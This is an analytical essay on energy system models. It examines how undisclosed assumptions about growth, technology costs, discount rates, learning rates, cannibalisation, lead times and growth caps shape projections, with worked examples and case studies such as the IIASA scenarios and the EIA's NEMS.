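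Much of the difference begins with assumptions about income growth. In one model, India MARKAL, income per head grows faster for forty years than it did in South Korea between 1980 and 2017, the fastest sustained growth of any large economy in that period. Three other models assume 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the remaining three assume 3 to 5 per cent. Over forty years, 3 per cent a year multiplies income by 3.3 and 6 per cent by 10.3. Spencer and Dubash estimate that total GDP in 2050 differs by an order of magnitude across the models. That may be too high, because the incomes per head they mention range from a little over 5,000 dollars to roughly 20,000, a factor of about four.

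The models also differ in how much energy they assume a given income requires. REMIND has more than twice the final energy demand of other models with similar GDP. In India MARKAL, industry uses 35 gigajoules per person by 2050 without climate policy. South Korea used about 44 at a similar income, but it was then exporting far more manufactured goods than it imported, while India has long imported more than it exported. In WITCH's scenarios with climate policy, by contrast, industrial energy use per person falls to less than half its 2018 level while the urban share of the population rises from about a third to more than half. This is a strong assumption because new cities need steel and cement.

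Transport and buildings show similar gaps. In WITCH and AIM/CGE, transport energy per person hardly changes while income per person more than doubles, even without climate policy. Five of the seven models put energy use in Indian buildings in 2050 below 12 gigajoules per person, which is what Indonesia, with a similar climate, used in 2018. Moving from moderate to strong policy saves 3.3 per cent of final energy in AIM/Enduse and almost 40 per cent in WITCH. The models also start from different fuel mixes for 2010, even for fuels with official statistics.

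Spencer and Dubash conclude that assumptions about growth and economic structure affect emissions at least as much as climate policy does. Their evidence supports a weaker claim. They compared charts and did not calculate variance shares, and each model had its own growth path, so they could not separate the effect of growth from that of the equations. The policies they grouped as similar also differed. Under strong policy, the global models kept to a worldwide carbon budget for 2°C, while each national team chose its own limit for India, so policy may explain some of the gap within that group. Leaving out India MARKAL, whose final energy demand is an order of magnitude above that of any other model, would also narrow the range sharply.

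In a 2020 article on the project's results, Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the huge gap in energy use between the two national models mostly to "different GDP growth assumptions". According to Spencer and Dubash, Schaeffer and colleagues neither stated those assumptions nor justified them.

Spencer and Dubash therefore wrote the missing storylines themselves. They called the India MARKAL results "India becomes South Korea" and the AIM/CGE results "two-speed India", in which the countryside stagnates and keeps burning wood and other biomass while the cities run on electricity. A government that wanted to cut emissions would have to clean up a vast industrial sector in the first storyline, but would have little growth in industrial or transport demand to deal with in the second. The storylines are a reconstruction, though, and the modelling teams may have had other reasons for their numbers.

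Some newer work on India is more open about its assumptions. *A multi-model framework for identifying affordable low-carbon electricity pathways for India* (2026) includes a table of the assumptions behind each electricity demand scenario. The reference scenario follows the International Monetary Fund's projections of growth in income per head until 2027 and holds the 2027 rate from then on. Another scenario assumes faster growth, so that income reaches 5,000 dollars per head. The table also gives the interval between revisions of efficiency standards, four years for most appliances and six for fans.

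Other entries in the table are vaguer. For parts of industry, demand depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which electricity demand rises when GDP rises by 1 per cent. The table attributes differences in this elasticity between scenarios to more or less electrification and better or worse efficiency, without giving numbers. An outsider could rebuild the reference growth path from the table, but would have to find the elasticities elsewhere.

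### Replies from modellers

Some critics go further and argue that modellers choose their assumptions arbitrarily, a charge the economist Robert Pindyck has made against integrated assessment models. Ellenbeck and Lilliestam (2018), in *How modelers construct energy costs*, reply that the choices are reasoned. They identify nine decisions, each with several "correct" answers that a modeller can justify within a particular school of thought. Modellers also borrow values that their colleagues already accept, partly because a large model has too many variables for one team to research.

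This is a reasonable defence against the charge of arbitrariness, but it strengthens the case for disclosure, because if several answers are defensible, a reader needs to know which one the team chose and why. Borrowing values may also explain why some assumptions go undisclosed, since people rarely write down what nobody around them questions. Ellenbeck and Lilliestam worked from published literature and did not study how particular teams made their decisions, so their account shows where such conventions can enter a model but not how often they do.

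Licences are a more practical obstacle. The EIA takes its projections of the American economy from a commercial S&P Global model, which it can't share. A licence on a model need not stop a team from publishing the figures it took from the model, and the EIA does publish its growth rates. But outsiders can't see how those rates would change if energy became cheaper or more expensive.

Another worry is that openness will create pressure for every study to use the same numbers, which may be impossible when a model, like E3ME, calculates some of them itself. *Standardizing case study descriptions for multi-energy systems and networks modeling* (2026) covers systems that combine several forms of energy, such as electricity and heat. It lists undocumented assumptions among the reasons similar studies disagree, but says full replication may be impossible because the systems are so specific. It proposes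 that researchers at least make studies comparable, for example by testing their methods on shared reference cases.

Disclosure, however, only requires each team to state the values it assumed, which can differ from those of other teams. Fejzic and colleagues deliberately left their eight Nordic models unaligned to see how far independent teams would differ on similar policy questions, and they argue that readers can interpret such a comparison only if the assumptions are visible.

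In a 2015 review of studies of India, Dubash and colleagues recommended that they all share a reference scenario with common assumptions about growth and current policy. In a later review, Spencer and Dubash recommended contrasting storylines. A shared reference makes studies easier to compare, but if every team assumes 7 per cent growth, their results will agree more closely than the uncertainty about India's economy justifies. If each team instead chooses its own growth rate and states it, the studies avoid that problem and readers can still compare them.

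### What a published scenario should state

Most of the failures above would disappear if modellers stated the following for every scenario:

1. The conditions that must hold for the projection to follow, and whether the team considers them likely.
2. The cut-off date for the policies it includes, and whether governments carry them out in full.
3. Population and GDP for each year, with the currency, the price year and the method of converting between currencies.
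4. The physical activity behind the GDP, such as tonnes of steel and cement, distances travelled and air conditioners per household.
5. The cost, efficiency and lifetime of each technology by year and region, and what the cost includes.
6. The discount rates, the final year, and how the model treats plants that outlast it.
7. Any caps on growth, excluded technologies and correction factors.
8. The base year and the source of its data.
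9. Which numbers the team supplied and which the model calculated.
10. The version of the code, the input files, and the software and licences that someone would need to rerun it.

By this standard, the EIA does fairly well on the early items. The central case in its projection for the United States, *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), is based on laws and regulations in force in December 2025, and the agency warns that this case is not the most likely of the eleven. GDP grows by 1.7 per cent a year in the central case, 1.2 per cent in the low-growth case and 2.2 per cent in the high-growth case. In the case with cheap zero-carbon technology, overnight capital costs (the cost of building a plant, without interest during construction) fall to 40 per cent below the central case by 2050. A separate series, *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), presents the model's main input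 data and parameters.

The description of the high electricity demand case is less exact. In this case, the number of servers for artificial intelligence grows exponentially until 2050, but the description gives no growth rate. Over 25 years, growth of 5 per cent a year would multiply the number of servers by 3.4, and growth of 10 per cent by 10.8.

A model can be hard to rerun even when its code is public. The EIA uses the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS), and EIA's *Download the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS)* (2026) states that the open code allows the public to replicate the results. But according to EIA's *NEMS* (2024), the code repository that the agency opened in 2024 and still updates, users must buy several commercial software packages, and a typical full run takes about 11 hours on the agency's servers. Users also need a licence from S&P Global if they want the modelled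 economy to respond to changes in energy. Without one, they can run NEMS with fixed economic inputs.

The assumed growth rate is public, but nobody can freely rerun NEMS with a different one. Even the EIA can choose only from the three growth scenarios in the S&P model, though it plans to widen the range.

When the EIA first released the NEMS code, its administrator at the time warned that the files mixed data and code in ways that are hard to separate (DeCarolis, 2024, *EIA releases NEMS open source*). Someone who wants to change the assumed cost of a solar panel may therefore have to search the program for the number.

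The EIA designed a successor, Project BlueSky, to remove such obstacles. DeCarolis and colleagues planned to keep all data out of the code, write every module in one language, and publicly track each change line by line. A separate tool would record how raw data became model inputs. They also included two methods for estimating how much a change in an input would affect the results without rerunning the model. The first prototype covered only electricity, hydrogen and household demand, and used test data that do not describe any real country.

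EIA said in *BlueSky Prototype*, an early version of the project's notes, that work on a full-scale model would begin in 2025. It released an updated prototype in April 2025 and then paused development, citing "current resource constraints" in the project's code repository, *BlueSky* (2024). By that August the agency had lost more than 100 of its roughly 350 staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *Key US Energy Data Delayed or Suspended as DOGE Staff Cuts Bite* (2025). EIA staff have continued to work on the old model, and most of the code connecting its modules is now in Python, a widely used open-source language.

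## Cost parameters

Even when a team publishes every cost it assumed, readers also need to know how much the projection would change if one of those costs were slightly wrong. A small error can have a large effect because the model compares the costs of different technologies. If solar and gas cost nearly the same, a change of a few per cent can change which is cheaper. The model then builds more of the cheaper technology, which in some models lowers its cost further.

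### Levelized cost and the discount rate

FTT:Power and many other models make this comparison with levelized cost. For any plant, it is:

L = [Σₜ (Iₜ + Mₜ + Fₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ] / [Σₜ Eₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ]

Here r is the discount rate. In year t, I, M and F are spending on construction, maintenance and fuel, and E is the electricity produced.

A solar farm's owner pays almost all the costs at the start and then sells electricity for decades. A gas plant's owner buys much of the fuel in the same years the plant sells its electricity, so discounting reduces both the fuel costs and the revenue. A higher discount rate therefore raises the levelized cost of solar more than that of gas.

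Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solar farm costs 800 dollars per kilowatt to build, needs 14 dollars of maintenance a year and produces 1.5 megawatt-hours a year. A gas plant costs 1,000 dollars per kilowatt, produces 5 megawatt-hours a year and spends 34 dollars on fuel and maintenance for each of them. Both last 30 years. Their levelized costs, in dollars per megawatt-hour, are:

| Discount rate | Solar | Gas |
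|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 46 |
| 7% | 52 | 50 |
| 10% | 66 | 55 |

Solar and gas cost the same at a discount rate of a little over 6 per cent. Lowering the rate from 7 to 4 per cent helps solar as much as cutting its construction cost by 28 per cent. A cost-minimising solver with no other limits would build only solar at 4 per cent and only gas at 10 per cent. Under the preference formula from FTT:Power, 57 per cent of investors would prefer solar at the 4 per cent rate and 41 per cent at the 10 per cent rate.

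A realistic range for the discount rate is three percentage points either way. Burton and colleagues start from a market-based rate for each technology in each region, then move all the rates up or down together by as much as three points, with a floor of 2 per cent. Moving them together does not cancel the effect, since both technologies in the table face the same rate. Their 25-to-35-year range for a panel's lifetime matters much less. At a 7 per cent discount rate, it changes the invented solar farm's electricity cost only from 55 to 51 dollars, because output three decades away counts for little today.

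The right discount rate depends on interest rates, risk and what investors could earn elsewhere, so it differs between countries. *Are we too pessimistic?*, a 2025 review of 40 studies by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, found that many published cost projections use an arbitrary rate instead.

### The learning curve

Modellers usually project the cost of building solar farms with a learning curve:

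C = C₀ × (x / x₀)ᵇ

C₀ is the cost today, x₀ is the cumulative capacity today, and C is the cost once cumulative capacity reaches x. The exponent b is negative. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2ᵇ, so the learning rate is 1 − 2ᵇ. Burton and colleagues let b for solar vary between −0.473 and −0.165, with a mean of −0.319:

| Exponent b | Fall per doubling | Cost left after four doublings | Growth in capacity that halves the cost |
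|---|---|---|---|
| −0.473 | 28% | 27% | 4.3 times |
| −0.319 | 20% | 41% | 8.8 times |
| −0.165 | 11% | 63% | 67 times |

The last column shows how much the exponent matters. The fast rate is about two and a half times the slow one, but at the slow rate the world must install about fifteen times as much solar to reach the same cost. For wind, Burton and colleagues use a slower range, equivalent to cost falls of 6 to 19 per cent per doubling.

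Past data do not show which learning rate is right. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a survey in which 13 studies of solar found learning rates from 10 to 47 per cent, with an average of 23 per cent. For onshore wind, the rates ranged from minus 11 to 32 per cent, so in some data costs rose as capacity grew. The studies covered different regions and years. Many used prices because manufacturers keep their costs private, but prices also change with shortages and gluts. It is uncertain whether deployment causes the fall in cost, since cheaper panels also lead people to install more of them.

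Learning rates also depend on which costs they cover. Solar modules (panels) fall in price by about 26.7 per cent per doubling, according to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026). That is near the top of the range in the table, but it excludes the inverters, land, cables and labour that a solar farm also needs. One projection in the 2025 review uses learning rates of 25 per cent for modules, 20 per cent for inverters and 10 per cent for everything else.

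Suppose that these three parts make up 40, 10 and 50 per cent of the cost of a new farm. The first doubling lowers the total cost by 17 per cent. The fourth lowers the remaining cost by only 15 per cent, because the parts whose costs fall more slowly make up a larger share of the total by then. A modeller who applied the module rate to the whole farm would forecast a cost of 32 per cent of the original after four doublings, while using a separate rate for each part gives about 50 per cent.

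### Deployment, cost and flips

In a model that includes a learning curve, building a technology lowers its cost, and the lower cost leads to more building. Suppose that a solver decides one year at a time, that gas costs 50 dollars per megawatt-hour, and that solar starts at 52. The solver builds only gas, so solar gains no experience and its cost stays at 52. If solar starts at 49, the solver builds only solar. If each doubling of cumulative capacity cuts the cost by 20 per cent (applied, for simplicity, to the whole levelized cost), solar costs about 20 dollars after four doublings. A 6 per cent difference in solar's starting cost therefore leads to a 2.6-fold difference in its later cost.

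A solver that optimizes over the whole period may build solar at a loss in the early years because its total includes the later savings. The flip still happens, but at a higher starting cost. Diffusion models respond more gradually because some investors choose solar even when it is slightly more expensive, so costs keep falling. A difference in the starting cost still compounds over time.

Most of the models that inform climate policy leave out the effect of deployment on cost. *Looking under the hood* (Krey, Guo and colleagues, 2019) compared the technical and cost assumptions of fifteen integrated assessment models, eight global and seven national. Only three, REMIND, WITCH and IMAGE, calculate the cost of solar and wind from cumulative capacity. In the other twelve, modellers set future costs before running the model, so a policy that triples solar construction doesn't change the modelled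 cost of solar.

The strength of the feedback varies even among the three. In REMIND's results for Brazil, solar costs about 400 dollars per kilowatt less in 2030 with climate policy than without it. In WITCH the difference is about 180 dollars, and in IMAGE it is very small.

A model can also flip without any learning. The classic case is *Energy in a Finite World*, a 1981 study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna. More than 140 scientists worked on it over seven years. Its cost-minimising supply model produced scenarios to 2030 for seven world regions, with a large role for nuclear power. Bill Keepin, who came to IIASA in 1981 to work with the models, traced the source of that result.

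*A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983) reports that electricity from ordinary nuclear reactors cost the equivalent of 15.5 dollars per megawatt-hour in the model, in 1975 prices. The fast breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, became available in 2000 at 16.3 dollars. In the scenario for western Europe, Japan and a few other rich countries, cheap uranium ran out in 2005, which raised the cost of electricity from ordinary reactors to 16.7 dollars. That made breeders 2 per cent cheaper, so the solver added breeders as fast as the model's limits allowed and phased out ordinary reactors.

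The date of that switch depended on a guess about how much uranium was cheap. In the low-growth scenario for Latin America, the modellers had classed 1.6 per cent of the region's uranium as cheap. Raising this share to 8.7 per cent delayed the price rise until after 2030, and the model's solution then included no breeder reactors.

Keepin also tested the low-growth scenario for the United States and Canada. Raising the cost of nuclear power by 16 per cent and the limit on coal mining by 7 per cent increased coal's share of electricity in 2030 from 8 to 85 per cent and cut nuclear power's share from 77 per cent to zero.

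IIASA's team had tested higher electricity costs by doubling the cost of every technology at once. This reduced demand by 8 per cent but left the order of the technologies unchanged, so the test could not reveal the problem. A 1975 IIASA report on an early version of the model had found that, when costs were varied separately, one technology could supply anything from none of the energy to more than 70 per cent of it. The later reports did not cite this finding. Keepin and Brian Wynne, who studied the use of science in policy, published the criticism in *Nature* in 1984.

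Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, replied on behalf of the study, which Häfele had led. They accepted that models of this type switch technologies at the slightest cost advantage and that reality mostly doesn't. But they said Keepin had mistaken the model's purpose, which was to keep many assumptions consistent across regions, not to forecast. They also argued that, in the region containing western Europe, coal could not have replaced nuclear power at any price, because coal mining and imports had already reached their limits. When they put Keepin's two changes for North America into the full model, coal's contribution rose, but the result differed from the one he had worked out by hand.

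The reply about coal limits is partly sound, since a limit based on mines and harbours is easier to defend than a 2 per cent cost difference 25 years ahead. But if the limits prevent the flip, they largely decide the projection, and modellers chose those too. Keepin also found that the scenarios mostly reproduced the limits fed into the model.

### The costs that modellers use

Actual inputs differ by far more than 2 or 16 per cent. In the models that Krey and colleagues compared, the highest capital cost was about three times the lowest for both solar and gas plants. They then calculated a levelized cost without fuel for each model, using a 5 per cent discount rate throughout. The highest was only about twice the lowest, partly because some teams that assumed expensive plants also assumed longer lifetimes. In GCAM, for example, a gas plant runs for 45 years, compared with 30 in MESSAGE.

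The spread in costs may matter less than it seems to, because technologies compete only with others in the same model. Krey and colleagues point out that if every technology costs half as much in one model as in another, the two may produce a similar mix, though total investment will differ by a factor of two. Solar's share depends on its cost relative to gas, nuclear power and wind. Their comparison also suggests that the modelling teams were not unusually careless, since the published cost assessments they could draw on varied almost as much.

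Later reviews have looked mainly at renewables. They report these ranges for the capital cost of solar in 2050, per kilowatt:

| Review | Studies covered | Range for 2050 | Highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues (2021) | about 20 | $300–1,600 | over 5 |
| Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues (2025) | 40 | $160–630 | about 4 |
| Bredemeier and colleagues (2026) | 60 | €166–720 | 4.3 |

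The first row comes from *Plummeting costs of renewables* (Xiao, Junne and colleagues, 2021). The last row describes *Prospects for solar photovoltaics in highly renewable energy transition scenarios* (Bredemeier, Khalili and colleagues, 2026), the review mentioned earlier.

The top of the range has fallen by more than half since the first review, mostly because market costs fell below it. The world average fell from 1,210 dollars in 2018 to about 500 at the end of 2023. About 18 per cent of the studies in the latest review still assume more than 500 euros in 2050, which ISFH notes is more than some buyers already pay. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory has also lowered its projections. In 2015 it projected 1,500 dollars for large American solar farms in 2050, and by 2024 it had cut that to 700, both in 2024 prices.

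Both recent reviews describe solar projections as too pessimistic, but they are not independent judgements. Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland co-wrote both, and his group's own scenarios are among the most optimistic about solar.

Costs also differ between countries. In 2018, according to Xiao and colleagues, a kilowatt of capacity cost 793 dollars in India, 1,549 in the United States and 2,101 in Japan. A projection for one country can look pessimistic compared with the world average but still be reasonable for that country.

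Even the price year can be inconsistent within a single review. pv magazine's *Solar PV Capex could fall to $192/kW by 2050* reports that the low figure in the 2026 review is in 2019 euros and the high one is in 2017 euros. The 2025 review gives both 2021 and 2023 as the price year for its dollar figures.

### Setting a range, and the record so far

Modellers have three main ways to estimate how low or high a future cost might be. In an engineering estimate, analysts split a technology into parts, such as silicon, glass, factory equipment and finance, and work out how each could become cheaper. This shows which improvements would matter most. But it doesn't show how fast the parts will improve, so analysts have to get those rates from experts or learning curves. Because they start from today's design, they may also overlook a different one.

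In expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists directly for cost estimates, usually as a median with a 10th and a 90th percentile. Gambhir and colleagues describe three biases that tend to make the ranges too narrow: experts are overconfident, rely on the data that come to mind most easily, and stick too closely to their first estimate. A good interviewer gives them background data and asks what would have to happen for the cost to fall outside their range. Elicitation suits new technologies with no cost history, but in most of the energy studies, researchers asked only how research funding would change costs, not how deployment would.

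The third method fits a learning curve to past costs and estimates the uncertainty around it. The forecaster estimates b, measures how far the cost strayed from the curve in each past year, and simulates many futures with new deviations of similar size. Suppose that costs typically stray by 10 per cent a year, independently from year to year, and that capacity doubles four times in ten years at a learning rate of 20 per cent. The central forecast is 41 per cent of today's cost, with a 95 per cent range of about 22 to 77 per cent. This range is wider than the 27 to 63 per cent that came from varying b alone, even though it leaves out uncertainty in b.

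Ives, Righetti and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on decarbonising the global energy system*, used this approach with hundreds of thousands of simulations. They argue that the major climate models overestimated the cost of renewables because modellers used old data and placed unsupported limits on how far costs could fall. The cost of solar has fallen a thousandfold over fifty years, which supports their argument. But they chose how much each technology would grow, so their cost ranges assume that growth and do not cover uncertainty about adoption.

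The past record doesn't support a clear ranking of the three methods. Of the 40 studies in the 2025 review, only a handful stated how they forecast costs, and almost all of those used learning curves. Many projections were still too high, so using learning curves doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues trace the errors to low learning rates and outdated starting costs. For example, one battery projection applied a plausible learning rate of 16 per cent to costs from 2015.

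Cost forecasts have been both too high and too low. According to Gambhir and colleagues, forecasters over the past decade expected nuclear power to become cheaper than it did and underestimated the fall in the cost of offshore wind. They suggest that forecasters paid too little attention to finance, regulation, industrial experience and the policies that create a market. Shifting every range downwards would not correct both errors, so it is safer to make each range wide enough to include the results of more than one method.

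### Cannibalisation

Levelized cost treats every megawatt-hour as equally valuable, regardless of when the plant produces it. Solar farms in one region all produce most around midday, so as more are built, they push down the price of electricity in the hours when they have the most to sell. Analysts call this fall in market value cannibalisation and measure it with the value factor, the average price that solar output earns divided by the average price of all electricity.

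Burton and colleagues assume that solar's value factor falls by between 0.2 and 3.3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in its market share. If these are percentage points and the value factor starts at 1, it falls to between 0.98 and 0.67 when solar's share reaches 10 per cent. With an average electricity price of 50 dollars per megawatt-hour, solar then earns between 49 and about 34 dollars. If its cost fell from 52 to 40 dollars, as in the earlier example, solar would make a comfortable profit in the first case and a loss in the second. For wind, which blows at more varied hours, their range is 0.1 to 2 per cent.

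The range is wide because most of the measurements come from Europe and the United States, and Burton and colleagues set it by judgement from that literature. They also widened it to allow for batteries, power lines to other regions and customers who shift their demand to sunny hours, all of which slow the fall in solar's value as its share grows. The steepest rate in the range can't stay constant for long, because solar's value would reach zero at a share of about 30 per cent.

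Each doubling of solar capacity lowers cost by the same percentage, but cannibalisation lowers the value factor by more per doubling as solar's share grows. If demand is constant, going from 2 to 4 per cent of supply takes roughly one doubling, and so does going from 20 to 40. At a middling cannibalisation rate of 1.75 points per percentage point of share, the first lowers the value factor by 3.5 points and the second by 35. An error in the learning rate therefore has its greatest effect while solar is small, and an error in the cannibalisation rate matters more once solar is large.

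Learning depends mainly on how much solar the whole world has built, while cannibalisation depends on solar's share of one connected electricity market. In a country that already has a lot of solar, the value of new panels can therefore fall while building elsewhere continues to make them cheaper.

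## Lead times

A solar farm earns nothing until it runs, however cheap it is. Lead time is the time from the start of construction to first output. Planning and permitting come earlier and tie up comparatively little money, so a developer can prepare ten sites at once far more easily than build on all ten. The wait for a grid connection can overlap with any stage and depends more on the local network than on the technology. Modellers need to count these delays separately because they have different causes and effects.

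### Measured lead times

Published lead times often combine several phases of a project. The OECD's *Spatial Planning and Permitting*, a guide for European regulators, divides a renewable energy project into four phases: feasibility studies, permitting, arranging finance, and construction with commissioning (testing the plant before it enters full service). Lead time covers only the last phase, and strictly it ends when the plant first generates, which may be before the tests finish.

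The solar figures below come from the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI); *Renewable projects are getting built faster*, an article from the Australian National University (ANU); *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of ways to power data centres; and the uncertainty analysis by Burton and colleagues.

| Source | Period covered | Time for solar |
|---|---|---|
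| EPRI | Construction and commissioning | 1–2 years |
| EPRI | Whole project, including early development | 3–6 years |
| ANU | Whole project, including design and approvals | about 41 months |
| *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* | Permitting, design, construction and testing | 2 years, with storage |
| Burton and colleagues | Start of construction to first generation | 0.5–3 years (assumed range) |

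Estimates of how long it takes to build a solar farm can be as far apart as half a year and six years, mostly because sources count different things.

The largest set of measurements is in *A global analysis of renewable energy project commissioning timelines* (Gumber, Zana and Steffen, 2024), which covers 12,475 projects in 48 countries. It measures the time from receiving a permit to entering service, which includes arranging finance. Average times rose between 2005 and 2022 for every renewable technology studied. pv magazine's *PV commissioning times up by 6 months over past 20 years* (2024) puts the rise at half a year for solar, which is still the quickest, and 0.9 to 1.2 years for onshore wind. Project size made no significant difference. Solar became far cheaper over the same period, so the experience that lowers costs evidently doesn't shorten projects by itself.

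Australian solar projects took up to 83 months before 2011 and now take about half as long. But ANU also reports that construction and the final stages lengthened from 18 to 21 months, so the saving came from planning and approvals. A modeller who used the total would conclude that lead times had halved, when the part that matters had grown by a sixth. Western Sydney University's *Australian first study reveals renewable energy project lead-times*, which describes a study of 170 wind and solar projects, reports that commissioning now takes longer for solar. Australian farms already supply the grid during that stage, so some of the extra three months may come after first output, and whether they count depends on how lead time is defined.

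Permitting times vary even more. Approval for onshore wind takes three to nine years in the European Union, according to the OECD. About 80 GW of wind was waiting for permits there in 2023, five times what the EU had installed the year before. Researchers at UMass Amherst found that permitting took an average of about 250 days for 26 wind and solar projects in Massachusetts, with a median of 173.

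Nuclear plants are slow to build even after they have permits. Pressurised water reactors, the most common type, have taken about 7.7 years to build on average, according to *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), a study of fusion costs, and first-of-a-kind or very large ones have usually taken longer. Gas plants fall in between. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* assumes they take 40 to 42 months including permitting, or longer if the turbine arrives late.

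For grid connections, the same study uses the median time from a developer's first request to commercial operation. That period includes construction, so adding a lead time would count construction twice.

A similar overlap may affect the ranges Burton and colleagues use. They allow 0.5 to 3 years for solar and 1 to 3 for onshore wind, plus up to another year for the grid connection. They derived these ranges from Gumber's data, which start at the permit rather than at the start of construction. Unless they corrected for this, the upper ends include some time spent arranging finance, and perhaps some of the grid wait that they also add separately.

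### How delay limits growth

A longer lead time raises the cost of a plant because the owner pays interest for longer before earning anything. If the owner spends the money evenly and pays 7 per cent interest a year, interest adds about 2 per cent to the construction cost when construction takes half a year, 11 per cent when it takes three years and 31 per cent when it takes 7.7 years.

The effect on growth can be much larger. A plant under construction brings in no money for the next one, gives banks no evidence that the next one will pay, and keeps crews and equipment busy. The simplest way to represent this is to make additions proportional to the capacity that was running one lead time earlier:

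N′(t) = r N(t − τ)

N is running capacity, N′ is the rate of additions, and τ is the lead time. The rate r is how much new construction each running gigawatt leads to in a year, so with r = 0.5, developers start 50 GW a year when 100 GW is running. The plants entering service today are those that developers started τ years ago, when there were fewer running plants to fund them.

Now suppose that capacity grows steadily, as N(t) = N₀e^(gt). The left side of the equation becomes g N(t) and the right side becomes r e^(−gτ) N(t). Dividing both by N(t) gives:

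g = r e^(−gτ)

The growth rate g appears on both sides of the equation, so it has to be found by trial and error or with the Lambert W function, which gives g = W(rτ)/τ. The factor e^(−gτ) is the capacity one lead time ago as a fraction of today's. With r = 0.5 and a lead time of half a year, that fraction is 82 per cent, so the growth rate is about 0.41 a year. With a lead time of three years, the fraction is 48 per cent and the growth rate is 0.24.

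| Lead time (years) | Growth rate g (per year) | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 148-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 59-fold |
| 1 | 0.35 | 34-fold |
| 3 | 0.24 | 11-fold |
| 7.7 | 0.15 | 4.6-fold |

The industry would need an r of about 1.4 instead of 0.5 to grow 59-fold with a three-year lead time. For short lead times, 1/g is roughly 1/r + τ. At r = 0.5, running plants take two years to pay for an equal amount of new capacity. Adding half a year of construction brings that to 2.5 years, which gives a growth rate of 0.40.

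These values of g are on the high side for solar. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* (Nijsse, Mercure and colleagues, 2023) reports that solar capacity grew by 25 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020. If the lead time was one year, that growth rate implies an r of about 0.28.

The equation leaves out saturation. A technology that already supplies 2 per cent of electricity can't grow 59-fold unless demand grows too. The equation also holds r fixed, although falling costs would raise it and cannibalisation would lower it.

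The equation also omits retirement, but Mercure shows how to add it. His theory has an equation of the same form for an industry that reinvests its sales income in production capacity, with g replaced by the growth rate plus the rate at which capacity wears out. If 4 per cent wears out each year, the 59-fold growth falls to about 40-fold and the 11-fold growth to about 7.5-fold. This overstates the loss for solar, because such a fast-growing fleet consists mostly of new panels.

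The most questionable assumption is that firms must wait for old plants to earn money before they build new ones. A large utility can borrow against signed contracts and start the next project long before the last one runs. Suppose orders keep growing at 0.41 a year however many plants are running, and the lead time suddenly rises from half a year to three years. Capacity then follows its old path two and a half years late and reaches 21 times its starting level after ten years, compared with 11 times when growth depends on running plants. Small developers who sell one farm to pay for the next are closer to the second case. Forecasters therefore need to know how firms finance projects as well as how long the projects take to build.

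### Turnover rates in FTT:Power

FTT:Power has no explicit delay in its central equation. Lead times affect it through the replacement rate A. In the version that Mercure (2012), in *FTT:Power*, set out, the rate at which i replaces j is proportional to:

1 / (tᵢ Tⱼ)

Tⱼ is the lifetime of the old technology's plants, and the build-up time tᵢ is how long the new technology's industry takes to expand. Mercure's later theory makes tᵢ proportional to construction time for technologies that take years to build, because a firm has to finish one project before it can move its workers and equipment to the next.

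This can make a forecast very sensitive to lead times. In the earlier example, A was 0.5 a year in both directions, and solar took about 38 years to go from a tenth of the market to nine-tenths. If solar's build-up time rises by half and nothing else changes, A falls to 0.33 for solar replacing gas but stays at 0.5 for gas replacing solar. The same rise in share then takes about 350 years. If solar's build-up time rises by 60 per cent, this cancels its cost advantage and its share stays where it is.

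In the later theory, a technology's build-up time matters only relative to the market average. If every technology took twice as long to build, market shares would develop just as before. In the delay equation, by contrast, any increase in lead time slows growth. A shortage of electricians that delayed all power plants equally would therefore slow solar's growth in the delay equation but leave its share unchanged in the later theory.

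In the central run of Nijsse and colleagues' full model, which assumes no new policies, solar supplies 56 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050. When they doubled the time needed to install solar farms, to represent delays in expanding the grid, solar's median share in 2050 fell by 16 percentage points. Burton and colleagues also found that their results depended heavily on lead times, especially solar's.

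### Growth caps in optimisation models

A cost-optimising model does not limit how fast technologies spread unless the modeller adds a constraint, such as a construction time for each plant. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) compares a cost-minimising plan that includes construction times with one that sets them all to zero. Without them, the solver chose a more varied mix of 59.5 GW of gas, 21.7 GW of wind and 4.7 GW of solar, along with 42 GW of new transmission lines, many of them to remote windy areas. It used less storage than in the plan with construction times, probably because batteries are quicker to build than long power lines. So lead times can change which technologies a solver picks as well as how fast they spread.

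Models more commonly slow deployment with a growth cap, a rule that capacity can't rise by more than a set percentage, or a set number of gigawatts, in a year. Even modellers who are optimistic about renewables use growth caps. *Radical transformation pathway towards sustainable electricity via evolutionary steps* uses a model developed at LUT University, where Breyer works, to describe a path to fully renewable electricity. The modellers used past data to limit the speed of deployment "to avoid an unrealistically fast transition".

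Capping annual growth is sensible, since factories, crews and grids do limit it, but the cap can determine the forecast by itself. Suppose solar costs 40 dollars and gas 50, with no other limits. The solver builds as much solar as the cap allows every year. If the modeller bases the cap on solar's record of 25 per cent a year, capacity grows 9.3-fold in ten years. If the modeller uses onshore wind's record over the same decade, 12 per cent, it grows 3.1-fold. Changing the cost of solar to 30 or 45 dollars affects neither figure. A sensitivity test over that range would make cost seem unimportant, although at 51 dollars the solver would build no solar.

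Past growth is also a poor guide to the fastest possible growth, because it reflects the prices and subsidies of its time. Solar might have grown faster than 25 per cent a year if it had been cheaper. Nijsse and colleagues list growth caps, outdated data, missing learning curves and minimum costs as likely reasons why modellers failed to foresee solar's rise. They don't separate the effects of these four, and they are promoting a rival kind of model, but the example shows how a cap alone could have caused the failure.

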